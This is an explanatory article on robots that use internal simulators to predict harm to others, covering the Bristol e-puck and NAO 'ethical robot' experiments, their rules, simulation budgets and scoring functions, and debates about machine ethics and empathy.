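# Robots that simulate the consequences of their actions for people: experiments, limits and the question of empathy

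## Robots with a simulator inside them, before 2014

Some robots carry a computer simulation of themselves and their surroundings, and use it to try out actions before performing them. Most use the simulation for their own benefit, for instance to find a way of walking or to avoid a fall. In 2014, researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England had a robot also predict how each of its actions would affect another agent nearby, and change course when the simulation showed that agent coming to harm. The other agent was a *proxy human*, a simple robot standing in for a person. A robot with such a simulator and a rule about harm to others is known as an *ethical robot*, though the label does not imply moral understanding. The Bristol experiments and their successors have contributed to debates about robot safety, machine ethics, and whether a machine that predicts harm to someone has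 any part of empathy.

Most of the ingredients are older than the experiments. They come from psychology, philosophy and a handful of earlier robots.

### Seeing someone about to fall

A woman looking at her phone is walking toward an open hole a few steps away. You expect her to keep walking, so you step in her way. This takes hardly any thought, but it involves comparing a future in which you do nothing and she falls with one in which you step across and she stops or bumps into you.

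In *Robots with Internal Models*, Alan Winfield (2014), the roboticist behind the Bristol work, set out what a machine would need to simulate the consequences of its actions. The central part is an *internal model*, a mechanism inside a system that represents both the system and its current environment. In these robots the model is a *simulator*, a program that computes how the robot, the obstacles and any moving agents will move and collide over the next few moments, so its full name is a *simulation-based internal model*. The robot's program lists the *candidate actions*, which are the moves open to the robot next, such as turning left or standing still. It runs each one in the simulator, compares the results and only then acts. This procedure is called *generate-and-test*.

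Roboticists already had good simulators, which they used at their desks to develop control programs. Winfield noted that a simulator needs further abilities to work inside a robot. It must start from a copy of the real scene, with everything in its true position. It must run one action for a fixed period of simulated time, return to the starting state and run the next. It must also output the final state of each run in a form that another part of the program can evaluate. The robot's sensors must supply the position of every object and the speed and direction of everything that moves.

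Winfield's worked example has a robot, a person and a hole. The robot has four possible actions, and each predicted outcome gets a danger rating from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A slow collision is rated 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What the simulator predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
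| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

A robot that took account only of its own safety would turn left or stand still. Winfield's rule first checks whether the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. If so, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. If not, it picks the action least dangerous to the person, which here means going right and bumping into her. In that second branch the robot's own danger has no weight at all. (The Bristol group's name for the module that runs the candidates through the simulator is the *consequence engine*.)

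The outcome depends heavily on the ratings someone chooses, such as 4 for a bump and 10 for a fall, and on whether the simulator correctly predicts that the person will keep walking.

### The idea in psychology and philosophy

Roboticists usually trace the idea to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that one of the most basic properties of thought is its power to predict events. Craik divided reasoning into three steps. A person translates outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, derives new symbols from them, and translates the result back into outside events. This lets an engineer find out whether a bridge will hold a train without building and testing a series of bridges.

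Craik thought machines could do this too. One example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the same way as the tide. He argued that an animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He also recognized that any working model is a kind of analogy and must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. Roboticists now call one version of this problem the *reality gap*, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what real robots or people do.

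In two books of the mid-1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett placed the idea in an evolutionary scheme he called the "Tower of Generate and Test" (Godfrey-Smith, 2018, *Towers and Trees*). At the bottom are Darwinian creatures, which adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, one floor up, also learn by trial and error during their lives, but an error can kill them. Popperian creatures, on the third floor, can test an action internally and discard it without performing it. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, and the blogger Kerr (2006) quotes the remark behind the name, that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Winfield classed a robot with a simulator as Popperian.

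How might a brain do it? The neuroscientist Germund Hesslow proposed that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment, and Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, broke the proposal into three assumptions:

- The brain can start an action and suppress it before any muscle moves.
- The brain can activate its sensory areas from within, much as real sights and sounds do.
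- A suppressed action can set off the sensory activity that the real action would probably have caused, and this can prompt a further suppressed action, and so on in a chain.

The evidence for the first two assumptions is fairly strong. For example, the same frontal and parietal areas become active when pianists play a piece and when they only imagine playing it. One patient with damage to both parietal lobes, asked only to imagine a hand movement, made the movement without being aware of it. Hesslow conceded that there was little direct evidence for the third assumption, which matters most for choosing between actions, though there was plenty of indirect evidence.

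The robots perform the function Hesslow described but use a different mechanism, so his theory fits them less closely than citations of it in robotics suggest. Hesslow avoided the term "internal model" and held that the brain simulates with the same circuits it uses to move and perceive. A robot of the Bristol type simulates with a separate program, and can work normally with that program switched off.

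### Robots that tried things out internally

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that had to work out the shape of its own body (*Resilient Machines*, 2006). It had eight motorised joints, joint-angle sensors and two tilt sensors, but no description of how its parts fitted together.

The robot began with an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its program then produced 15 candidate self-models, each a different guess at the body's layout that could explain the readings. Next it searched for the movement for which the 15 models' predictions differed most, since that movement would best separate good guesses from bad ones. The robot performed it, and the cycle began again. After 16 cycles the program used the most accurate model to design a way of walking. Each full run took about 250,000 simulations but only 16 physical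 movements.

Bongard and colleagues compared the robot that chose its own tests with two versions that chose their movements at random, running each version 30 times. The robot that chose its own tests arrived at the correct body layout more often. They then had the real machine try 30 walking patterns designed in simulation. These moved it forward, which random movements did not, but the distances differed from the predictions, probably in part because friction is hard to simulate. When the experimenters removed the lower part of one leg, the robot revised its self-model and found a new gait. This task was easier because the program kept the known layout after the damage and varied only the size of the limbs.

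The aim was to reduce the number of physical trials. Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover cannot try hundreds of thousands of movements because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

The Cornell robot's model contained only the robot. The same year, Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga at Simon Fraser University in Canada included the surroundings as well. A conventional planner searches a map of all the states a robot can get into, but the robot in *Use Your Illusion* (Vaughan and Zuluaga, 2006) had no model of many of its own internal processes, so nobody could write such a map. Instead, the robot rehearsed the whole task in simulation to find out whether it could complete it. Vaughan and Zuluaga recommended the method above all for tasks with a high risk of robot "death", since a robot can learn the same lesson from a simulated death without suffering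 a real one. They showed a minimal version working both in simulation and on a real robot. Winfield considered their work perhaps the first experimental demonstration of a robot using a model of itself to foresee and avoid unsafe actions.

Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland called this ability *functional imagination*. Their paper *Architectures for functional imagination* (2009) defines it as a mechanism that lets an agent with a body simulate its own actions and their sensory consequences, and behave better as a result. Their most ambitious test machine was CRONOS, a humanoid with elastic, muscle-like actuators and 42 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), which made it very hard to control. In *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination* (Marques, Knight and colleagues, 2008), CRONOS had to knock an object off a table. It tried out movements in SIMNOS, a physics simulation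 of its body and surroundings, and judged the rendered images with its own sensory system. When a simulated movement worked, the robot performed it.

Simulating a body like that is slow. According to Winfield, the internal model of the related ECCE-Robot ran at about a quarter of real time on workstation-grade hardware, so one second of simulated movement took about four seconds to compute. That is tolerable when the object is sitting on a table, but too slow to help a person two seconds from a hole. A robot's *simulation budget* is the amount of simulated time it can compute before its next decision is due, and in a rescue that budget is small.

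These robots all used their simulators to complete tasks or avoid damage to themselves. None scored an action by how it would affect someone else.

### Rules about harm

A robot that simulates the outcomes of its possible actions and picks the action with the best outcome fits *consequentialism*, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its results. Rival views hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the better outcome, or that it matters whether you cause a harm or merely fail to prevent it. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) described the Bristol rescue robots as implementing "simple consequentialist ethics", with rules based on Asimov's laws.

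Those laws come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people, or to let them come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey people's orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, as long as this conflicts with neither of the others.

The clause about inaction in Asimov's First Law requires prediction, since a robot has to foresee a harm in order to prevent it. Winfield's example with the hole also shows that the law can conflict with itself, because the robot would injure the woman by bumping into her but would allow her to come to harm if it let her fall. The law forbids both without ranking them. The robot ranks them by their danger ratings, so it will hurt her a little to save her from something worse. Winfield accepted this, and did not suggest that following part of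 Asimov's scheme would make a robot ethical in a sense that an ethicist would recognise.

The philosopher James Moor pointed out a different problem in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Taken seriously, the First Law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to interfere with any of its owner's plans that carried some risk.

Moor's article is better known for its classification of machines:

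- An *ethical impact agent* has effects that matter morally, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security built into its design, like the warning device that alerts a pilot when the ground is close.
- An *explicit ethical agent* processes ethical information about varied situations, applies general principles to them and can work out reasonable answers when principles conflict.
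- A *full ethical agent* does this too and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal.

### Checking actions against logical rules

Before 2014, the best-known attempts to build ethical robots used explicit rules and had no simulator. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapon and holds constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no constraint prohibits it and at least one requires it.

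The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, working on medical care, described each possible action by how far it satisfied or violated a few duties, such as avoiding harm, doing good and respecting a patient's autonomy. A learning program then used cases on which ethicists agreed to derive a general principle for settling conflicts between the duties. By 2010 they had put a principle of this kind into a small humanoid robot that reminded patients to take their medicine. The principle determined when the robot should remind a patient again, accept a refusal or notify a doctor.

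This approach is attractive because people can read the rule, argue about it and see why the machine acted as it did. But the machine has to receive the relevant facts in the terms the rule uses. In the Andersons' system, for instance, a doctor entered beforehand how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Nobody can enter beforehand that a particular woman will reach a particular hole in three seconds. A simulator can compute that, but it cannot determine what to do about it, and Winfield's scheme uses an if-then rule for that. Much of the difference between the two methods is therefore in where the predictions come from.

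### Predicting other people

To predict whether the woman will be harmed, a robot has to predict what she will do. Philosophers and psychologists call the human version of this ability *theory of mind*. Some definitions require an understanding that other people have beliefs, including false ones. Winfield adopted a looser definition, the ability to explain and predict the actions of oneself and of other intelligent agents. Predicting where somebody will walk counts as theory of mind under Winfield's definition, but may not under the stricter ones.

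There are two main accounts of how people do it. According to *theory theory*, we apply rules about how people behave, some innate and some learned. You might know that people looking at phones tend to miss what is at their feet, and conclude that she will not stop. According to *simulation theory*, we use our own decision-making instead. You put yourself in her place, with her view of the street, and find that you would walk on. (Hesslow's theory has a similar name but concerns thinking in general.)

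A robot can contain a simulator and still predict other people by using a theory of how they behave. The simplest such theory, a *ballistic model*, assumes that a moving person will keep her present heading and speed, perhaps swerving around obstacles. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that the word "simulation" also covers two different things. A computer model of a storm calculates what the storm will do without resembling a storm, whereas a person who simulates another's decision goes through a similar process of deciding. Goldman held that only the second kind matters for theory of mind. Winfield replied that the first is of great interest for artificial theory of mind.

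Empathy needs a similar division. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person perceives, believes, wants or feels. *Affective empathy* is feeling something oneself in response to another's state. Either can occur without the other. A skilled swindler may read a victim's hopes accurately and feel nothing for the victim. A baby that cries when it hears another baby cry is feeling something in response, but with little or no understanding of the cause.

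Moor used "empathy" in roughly the affective sense, and worried that robots without it would overlook human needs. Moor suggested giving them a database of those needs and of the behaviour that signals them, so that a robot could understand people "through inference, although not through empathy". Some of that inference would count as cognitive empathy under the division above.

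## The first rescue experiment and how it worked, 2014

Winfield had been thinking about robots with internal simulators for a couple of years before the Bristol laboratory built one. The group got its chance in January 2014, when Christian Blum, a doctoral student in cognitive robotics at the Humboldt University of Berlin, joined for six months. Winfield recounted in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that Blum got the program running on real robots with help from Wenguo Liu, a Bristol researcher who knew the hardware well. The three presented their results that September in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014).

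The experiment used e-pucks, small wheeled robots for teaching engineering, about as wide as a hockey puck. One was the ethical robot, and another was the proxy human, which had no simulator, only a simple program for moving about and avoiding obstacles. The task was a version of Winfield's example of the woman and the hole.

### From sensing to acting

The design has six steps, which the robot repeats every half second:

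1. The *object tracker-localiser* supplies the positions and movements of the robot and everything around it.
2. The program lists the candidate actions. In the general design these come from the robot's ordinary controller. In the experiment the researchers fixed the list beforehand and kept it the same throughout.
3. The consequence engine runs the candidate actions one by one. The simulator moves both agents, the robot and the proxy human, so it can register a collision between them or a fall by either.
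4. The *action evaluator* turns the physical result of each run into numbers for the danger to each agent.
5. The *safety/ethical logic* applies the rule about harm to those numbers. This is the ethical layer of the robot.
6. Once the engine has tested every candidate, it passes the scored actions to the *action selection* part of the ordinary controller, which drives the wheels.

Steps 4 and 5 roughly separate physics from ethics. The evaluator detects that someone ends up in the hole, and the logic determines how much it matters who that is. A designer could therefore change the rule and keep the simulator. Winfield noted on Robohub that a "bad" outcome might be unsafe, unethical, or one that violates a technical standard for robots. The separation is incomplete because the evaluator also assigns the numbers, and rating a bump at 4 and a fall at 10 is a judgement about harm.

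The simulator runs an exact copy of the robot's own control program to model the robot and uses a ballistic model for the proxy human. Winfield later described this combination as a hybrid of simulation theory and theory theory. The robot also assumes by default that the other agent is unaware of the danger.

All this runs alongside the ordinary controller. Winfield compared the engine to a governor and wrote on Robohub that it "doesn't tell the robot what to do, it tells it what not to do". Winfield had used this point in *Robots with Internal Models* to argue that adding the engine can't make the robot less safe. If the engine marks a safe action as dangerous, the robot is merely more cautious than it needs to be. If it marks a dangerous action as safe, the robot may perform that action, but it would have done so without the engine too.

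That argument works for an engine that only rules out actions the controller was already considering. It is much weaker for a rescue, where the robot leaves its route to go somewhere it otherwise had no reason to go. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the woman will fall, the robot will drive into the path of someone who was never in danger, whereas without the engine it would have continued past her.

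### Working through the rule

For each action *a*, the rule in the safety/ethical logic uses the danger to the robot, *r(a)*, and the danger to the person, *h(a)*.

- IF *h(a)* is the same for every action, allow the actions that are safe for the robot.
- ELSE allow the action or actions with the lowest *h(a)*.

The table repeats the danger ratings from Winfield's example and adds two columns of sums.

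| Robot's action | Danger to robot, *r* | Danger to person, *h* | *r* + *h* | *r* + *h* if a collision costs each of them 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ELSE branch picks ahead and right, the only action that lowers the person's danger, and ignores the robot's own 4.

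This causes trouble in a case that Winfield and colleagues did not discuss. Suppose the robot has two ways of stopping the woman. It can step in front of her, at a danger of 4 to each of them, or it can approach from another angle that carries it on into the hole. Her danger is 4 either way, so the ELSE branch allows both actions, although one destroys the robot for no benefit to anyone. The ordinary controller then has to choose between them, and if it selects the action that brings the robot closer to its destination, it could send the robot into the hole.

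In this case the rule doesn't match Asimov's Third Law, the law on self-protection, although Winfield thought it matched the First and Third Laws remarkably well. The problem can be fixed with one extra line that, among the actions that are best for the person, keeps only those least dangerous to the robot. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, worked with Winfield on a new version of the engine that does this, described in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015).

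The IF branch also applies when the woman will fall into the hole whatever the robot does. Her danger is then 10 in every row, so she counts as "equally safe" under every action, and the robot looks after itself. That seems reasonable when nothing can help her, but it means that a rescue depends on the simulator finding at least one action that changes what happens to her. If the simulated woman could walk straight through the robot, the simulator would never find such an action, and the robot would never leave the IF branch. The prediction therefore has to include some effect of the robot on the person, such as a collision that stops her.

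More than a decade later, Winfield described the choice slightly differently. In a talk written up as *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025), he said that the robot picks "ahead right" because it is the least unsafe outcome for the proxy human, and added that it has the "lowest combined outcome values". Both descriptions are true in the example, where that row has the lowest danger for the person and the lowest sum (8, compared with 10 for the next best).

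They are different rules, however, and a small change to the ratings separates them. If a collision cost the robot and the person 6 each, the sum for going ahead and right would be 12. Standing still would total 10. A robot that minimised the sum would therefore stand and watch the woman fall, while a robot following the IF-ELSE rule would still step in, since 6 is lower than 10. The two methods part company once a collision costs each of them more than 5. (This comparison is not Winfield's, and his remark may only have been a loose summary.)

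The difference matters because adding the two numbers gives the robot's safety the same weight as the person's, while the IF-ELSE rule always puts the person's safety first. That rule would send the robot into the hole even to lower the person's danger from 1 to 0.

### Thirty actions in half a second

A robot that reconsiders its options twice a second has half a second to simulate them all. The Bristol group used Stage, a free simulator that represents the scene in two dimensions, and on their laptop it ran at about 600 times real time. The simulation budget follows from that:

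- 0.5 seconds × 600 = 300 seconds of simulated time
- 300 seconds ÷ 10 seconds per action = 30 actions

Winfield and colleagues left out the time needed for scoring, which was negligible next to the simulation. They chose to look 10 seconds ahead because the robots were slow. In 10 seconds the proxy human covered 0.7 metres and the ethical robot at most 1 metre. (They also give the robot's top speed as 1.0 metre per second. That must be a slip, since at that speed it would cover 10 metres.)

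Looking only 5 seconds ahead would have let the robot simulate 60 actions within the 300 seconds, but it could then have detected the danger only when the proxy was within 35 centimetres of the hole. A longer look-ahead gives an earlier warning but leaves time for fewer actions, and predictions get less reliable the further ahead they reach.

The robot could simulate this much in half a second because its world was simple, with a flat floor, a few wheeled robots and a square hole. The humanoid ECCE-Robot's simulator ran at a quarter of real time, so in the same half second it would have simulated only an eighth of a second of movement, which is too little to test even one action.

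In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield had asked when a robot should run its simulator and how far ahead it should look. Ideally the simulator would start only when the robot sensed a possible hazard, since running it all the time takes a lot of computation. Too short a run misses the hazard, and too long a run slows the robot down. He thought the look-ahead should ideally adapt to the situation, but considered how to set it an open research problem. The 2014 experiment avoided both questions by running the engine continuously with a fixed look-ahead.

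### Choosing a spot on the floor

The four actions in the table suit one particular moment, with the hole directly ahead and the woman to the right. A real robot meets many arrangements, so the researchers replaced "left", "right" and "ahead" with places to go. They laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over an area of 1 metre by 1 metre around the hole and the robot's destination. Each point, including some inside the hole, was a candidate action, "move to this spot". This gave 30 actions, the number the budget allowed. A grid over the whole 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena would have taken too long to simulate.

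With thirty actions to score, the group needed an automatic method, so it used *potential functions*. A potential function gives every point on the floor a value. A robot that always heads for better values moves much as a ball rolls downhill.

One potential function drew the robot toward its destination, with a strength that depended on the remaining distance. The researchers added a stronger one that was zero unless the simulator predicted danger for another robot, in which case it favoured points that would bring the ethical robot closer to the one in danger. The program added the two functions together at each grid point. The safety/ethical logic then factored in the danger the simulator had predicted for every robot if the ethical robot went there. The functions included no penalty for getting close to another robot, because the e-pucks' own infrared sensors already prevented collisions.

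In the table, the robot finds a rescue by trying each action. The programmers of the experiment also gave the ethical robot a strong hint, a function that drew it toward the robot in danger. Winfield and colleagues wrote that this function was not strictly necessary, though it made the robot react significantly faster. They reported no trial without it, so it is hard to tell how well the robot would have done by simulation alone. The simulator was still essential for detecting the danger, because the function had no effect until a simulated proxy fell into the hole.

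Dennis and colleagues described the program that ran on the robots as scoring each action with a weighted sum of four parts: how close the action took the robot to its destination, whether it put the robot in danger, whether it put a proxy human in danger, and how close it took the robot to the proxies. The robot performed the action with the highest score. The program therefore did not contain the IF-ELSE rule in the form given above. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) gives much the same account.

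So Winfield's phrase about combined values is closer to the actual program than the IF-ELSE rule, provided the parts of the sum have unequal weights. Such weights can make a sum behave like a strict order of priority. If a collision scores 6 for the robot and 6 for the person, and the person's danger counts twice, going ahead and right scores 6 + 12 = 18 and standing still scores 0 + 20 = 20, so the robot steps in again. Any weight above 1.5 on the person's danger is enough in this example. Dennis and colleagues reported that the Bristol group chose its weights for this purpose, so that a bad enough outcome for a human ruled out an action however good it was in other respects.

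When a program uses a weighted sum, its order of priority depends on the sizes of the weights. Readers can see at once that the IF-ELSE rule puts the person first, but with a weighted sum they have to work out whether the weights guarantee this in every situation, including ones where several smaller considerations add up.

### The robot alone, then with a proxy human

The hole measured 60 by 60 centimetres. In trial 1 the ethical robot was alone in the arena, and the researchers chose its start and destination so that the direct route led into the hole. On its own, the potential function for the destination would have driven the robot in. The engine penalised actions that ended in the hole, so the robot went around, passing close to a corner. It avoided the hole in every run.

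Trial 2 kept the same start and destination and added the proxy human, which headed directly for the hole. Winfield and colleagues published a series of snapshots from a typical run:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Start of the run |
| 2.4 s | The ethical robot is on its way to its destination, and the proxy is moving toward the hole |
| 4.0 s | The engine predicts that the proxy will fall, and the ethical robot turns to intercept it |
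| 5.6 s | The ethical robot reaches the proxy's path |
| 9.4 s | The proxy is out of danger, and the ethical robot resumes its journey |
| 14.8 s | The ethical robot arrives |

The ethical robot prevented the fall in every run without touching the proxy. When the robot came close, the proxy's obstacle avoidance made it swerve away from the hole.

The researchers plotted the paths of all the runs on top of one another. The ethical robot's path in trial 2 differed from its path in trial 1 only in the middle, where it left its route to head off the proxy. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a trial with the proxy present and the rule switched off, because it shows that the robot did not simply happen to be passing.

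Winfield and colleagues did not say how many runs made up the perfect score in trial 2. Every run used the same layout, with the same hole and destination, and only small differences in starting position and timing. The trial therefore shows that the method works repeatedly in one situation on real hardware, which is what the group meant by calling it a proof of principle. It doesn't show how often the method would work if the proxy came from another direction or the robot had less time.

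Real hardware still made the task harder than a simulation would have. The proxy did not travel in a perfectly straight line, so the ballistic model was always slightly wrong. The robot coped because it threw away its old predictions every half second and started again from the latest positions. At 10 centimetres per second it could travel only 5 centimetres before the next correction, and the predictions improved as it got closer to the proxy and had less of the future to predict. (The group measured the simulator's errors only in later work.)

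In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Winfield (2014) recalled that the group had begun writing up the results at this stage but wanted something more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second proxy human, in danger at the same time as the first, and the robot did much worse.

### What the researchers supplied

A person who stops a stranger from falling into a hole has to notice the hole, judge the stranger's path, think of a way to help and carry it out. The e-puck did only some of these steps with its own equipment.

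The hole was virtual, an area of floor that the researchers had defined in software. Winfield wrote that they "just 'tell'" the ethical robot where it is. The proxy did not have this information and drove on as if the floor were clear. The ethical robot also did not have to work out that a hole is dangerous. The researchers had programmed its surroundings into the simulator in advance, and it could not have responded if those surroundings had changed.

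A commercial motion-capture system called Vicon located the proxy for the ethical robot. Vicon tracked the reflective balls on each e-puck's yellow plastic "hat" and sent the positions to the program. This gave the ethical robot much better information than its own sensors could, since they detected only obstacles at short range.

The simulator was too demanding for the e-puck's small Linux computer, so it ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. The researchers also ran the consequence engine and the action selection on the laptop, to reduce delays and make data easier to record. The robot's onboard computing handled only low-level wheel control, at ten updates per second, and infrared obstacle avoidance. Winfield argued on Robohub that the simulator was "logically" inside the robot even though it was physically elsewhere.

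He has a good case there, since a faster computer on the robot could do the same job without changing the method. The motion capture is a bigger limitation, because a robot on a street would have to find holes and people with its own cameras, and a person it failed to see would not appear in its simulator.

The proxy's swerve matters even more, because the rescue depended on it. The proxy could not detect the hole, but it reliably detected the robot and turned away. A person looking at a phone might not notice the robot, or might step around it and carry on into the hole. The ethical robot had no other way to help, because it could not call out or hold on to anyone and was too small to block a person's way.

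The swerve also meant that the experiment never tested the hardest part of Winfield's example, whether a robot would accept a lesser harm to prevent a greater one. In the table, the rescue means a collision that is risky for both parties, but in the arena the robot only had to take a detour. Winfield explained in his 2025 talk that the 4 for a collision stood in practice for "simple obstacle avoidance, so no collision at all". The trials did test whether a robot could predict danger to another agent in time and interrupt its own task to prevent it.

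### The claim to be first

In the same talk, Winfield said trial 2 was, to the best of his knowledge, "the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot". Susan and Michael Anderson had made a similar claim in 2010 about the humanoid Nao that reminded patients to take their medicine. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, they called it the first robot, as far as they knew, whose actions depended on an ethical principle.

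In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) named the Andersons' Nao and the 2014 e-pucks as the only robots they knew of with even limited moral principles. Of the two, the Nao came first, four years before the e-pucks.

The word "explicitly" makes the 2025 claim harder to defend. The term comes from Moor's classification, and the Andersons' robot was closer to Moor's explicit agents than the e-puck was, because it had to settle conflicts between several duties. The e-puck applied one fixed order of priority to one kind of emergency.

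The e-puck was probably the first robot to use a simulator to protect someone else. Whereas the Andersons' robot got its facts about harm from a doctor, the e-puck computed the harm itself from the positions and speeds of the things around it, and then moved to prevent it.

Some critics also object to the word "ethical". Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues that researchers use words like "moral" and "ethical" without enough justification, for robots whose behaviour often has more to do with safety. The two trials show why someone might think so. The same engine kept the ethical robot out of the hole in trial 1 and the proxy out of it in trial 2, and the main change to the scoring was that it now counted danger to another agent. A lift door that reopens when someone is in the way also interrupts its task to keep a person safe, but few people would call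 it ethical. Unlike the door, the e-puck compares the predicted results of thirty actions before it moves, but its programmers had already decided which results were better.

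## Humanoid robots that protect, obey and preserve themselves, 2016–2017

By July 2015 the Bristol group had begun repeating the rescue with the NAO, the same type of small humanoid robot the Andersons had used. In a blog post that month, Winfield (2015) explained that humanoids are better suited to research on how people and robots interact, and that a NAO can speak and gesture. The ethical robot did not speak or gesture in the first trials, which the Bristol researcher Dieter Vanderelst programmed. It saved the proxy human by walking into the proxy's path.

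The published experiments added spoken orders. The e-puck had only a destination and a rule about harm, but the NAO might have to choose between a person's safety, that person's instructions and its own survival. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) described a program that ranks these in the order of Asimov's laws. They published a revised version of the paper in a journal the following year. They used the laws because, unlike general moral theories such as utilitarianism, the laws were written for robots. However, they gave the laws no special status and doubted that they would suit practical applications.

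### A layer that can overrule the controller

Most robot controllers fit a scheme with three levels. The top level sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door, and the bottom level turns each task into movements. Vanderelst and Winfield added an ethical layer, which predicts and scores the outcomes of the actions the controller proposes, much as the e-puck's program did. The layer can then forbid an action or impose one.

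When the NAO's ethical layer finds a much better option, it replaces the robot's target position with a new one. The layer therefore does more than the governor in Winfield's earlier comparison, which only rules out actions.

Vanderelst and Winfield accepted that human brains probably use the same machinery for moral decisions as for other decisions. They gave practical reasons for a separate layer, which engineers can test apart from the controller, move to another robot, or give different rules for a different job. The layer also has all the data behind each decision, so it could justify the decision to a person afterwards. They proposed a module that would put these justifications into plain language, but did not build it for the experiments.

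### Guessing where the proxy is going

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B, as destinations. The researchers designated one table as dangerous. A blue NAO was the ethical robot and a red one was the proxy human. Both wore helmets with reflective beads, and four overhead cameras tracked them 30 times a second, so the ethical robot again did not have to find the proxy human with its own sensors.

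About once a second, the program went through these steps:

1. It measured the angle between the proxy's gaze and the direction of each table. The table with the smaller angle counted as the proxy's goal.
2. It drew a straight line from the proxy to that table as the predicted path.
3. It listed up to five target positions for the ethical robot, namely the two tables and three evenly spaced points on the predicted path. If the proxy was standing still, it listed only the tables.
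4. For each target, it extrapolated the movement of both robots along straight lines at their estimated speeds. If they came within 0.5 metres of each other, it assumed that obstacle avoidance would stop them both there. Otherwise it assumed that each would reach its destination.
5. It scored the two end positions by their distance from the dangerous table.

The e-puck's ballistic model had extended the proxy's current motion without guessing its destination. Vanderelst and Winfield argued that guessing the goal can give a robot more time. Suppose a woman is running down a corridor with a package for room 221, and opening that door is dangerous. A robot that works out where she is going can stop her before she reaches for the handle.

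Gaze was an unusually good clue to a robot's goal in the arena, because the researchers had programmed both robots to turn their heads toward their goals and there were only two possible goals. The gaze of the woman looking at her phone would be a poor clue, because it has nothing to do with the hole. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later rebuilt the experiments in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, and their program inferred the goal from the proxy's direction of travel instead.

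The list of targets also gave the robot much of the solution. Three of the five positions were on the proxy's path, so the programmers had already thought of blocking the proxy, and the robot only had to work out whether and where to do it. In the journal version, Vanderelst and Winfield defended a short list by citing research on human reasoning, in which the best-fitting model assumed that people evaluate only two or three strategies at a time. A short list does save time, but this research is weak evidence about how many positions a robot needs to consider.

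The journal version also lists the assumptions that the robot made about the human:

- The human walks in a straight line to the goal.
- The human's safety depends on the distance from the dangerous place.
- The human stops when closer than 0.5 metres to the robot.
- The human prefers the robot to follow orders.

As in the e-puck trials, the researchers had programmed the proxy to behave this way, so the experiments could not show how well the predictions would work for a real person. Vanderelst and Winfield thought a good model of the human might be the hardest part of the design, but they believed a limited model could be enough for a robot with a narrow job. Their examples were a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her out of bed.

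### Turning distance into a score

In Winfield's example with the hole, high numbers meant danger. The NAO's ethical layer uses a *desirability score*, for which high numbers are good. It first gives each robot a safety score *q*, based on the predicted final distance *d* from the danger in metres:

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The 0.25 sets the midpoint of the rise and the 10 sets its steepness. Vanderelst and Winfield chose both numbers arbitrarily and reported that other values gave qualitatively similar results.

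| Distance from danger | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.076 |
| 0.25 m | 0.500 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.5 m | 0.924 |
| 1 m | 0.999 |

At the dangerous spot itself, for instance, the exponent is −10 × (−0.25) = 2.5. Since exp(2.5) is about 12.18, the score is 1/(1 + 12.18), or about 0.076.

The program counts the human as out of danger when the score is above 0.75. The curve reaches 0.75 when exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)) = 1/3, so *d* = 0.25 + (ln 3)/10, or about 0.36 metres. Beyond half a metre the curve is almost flat, so keeping someone two metres from the danger rather than one barely raises the score.

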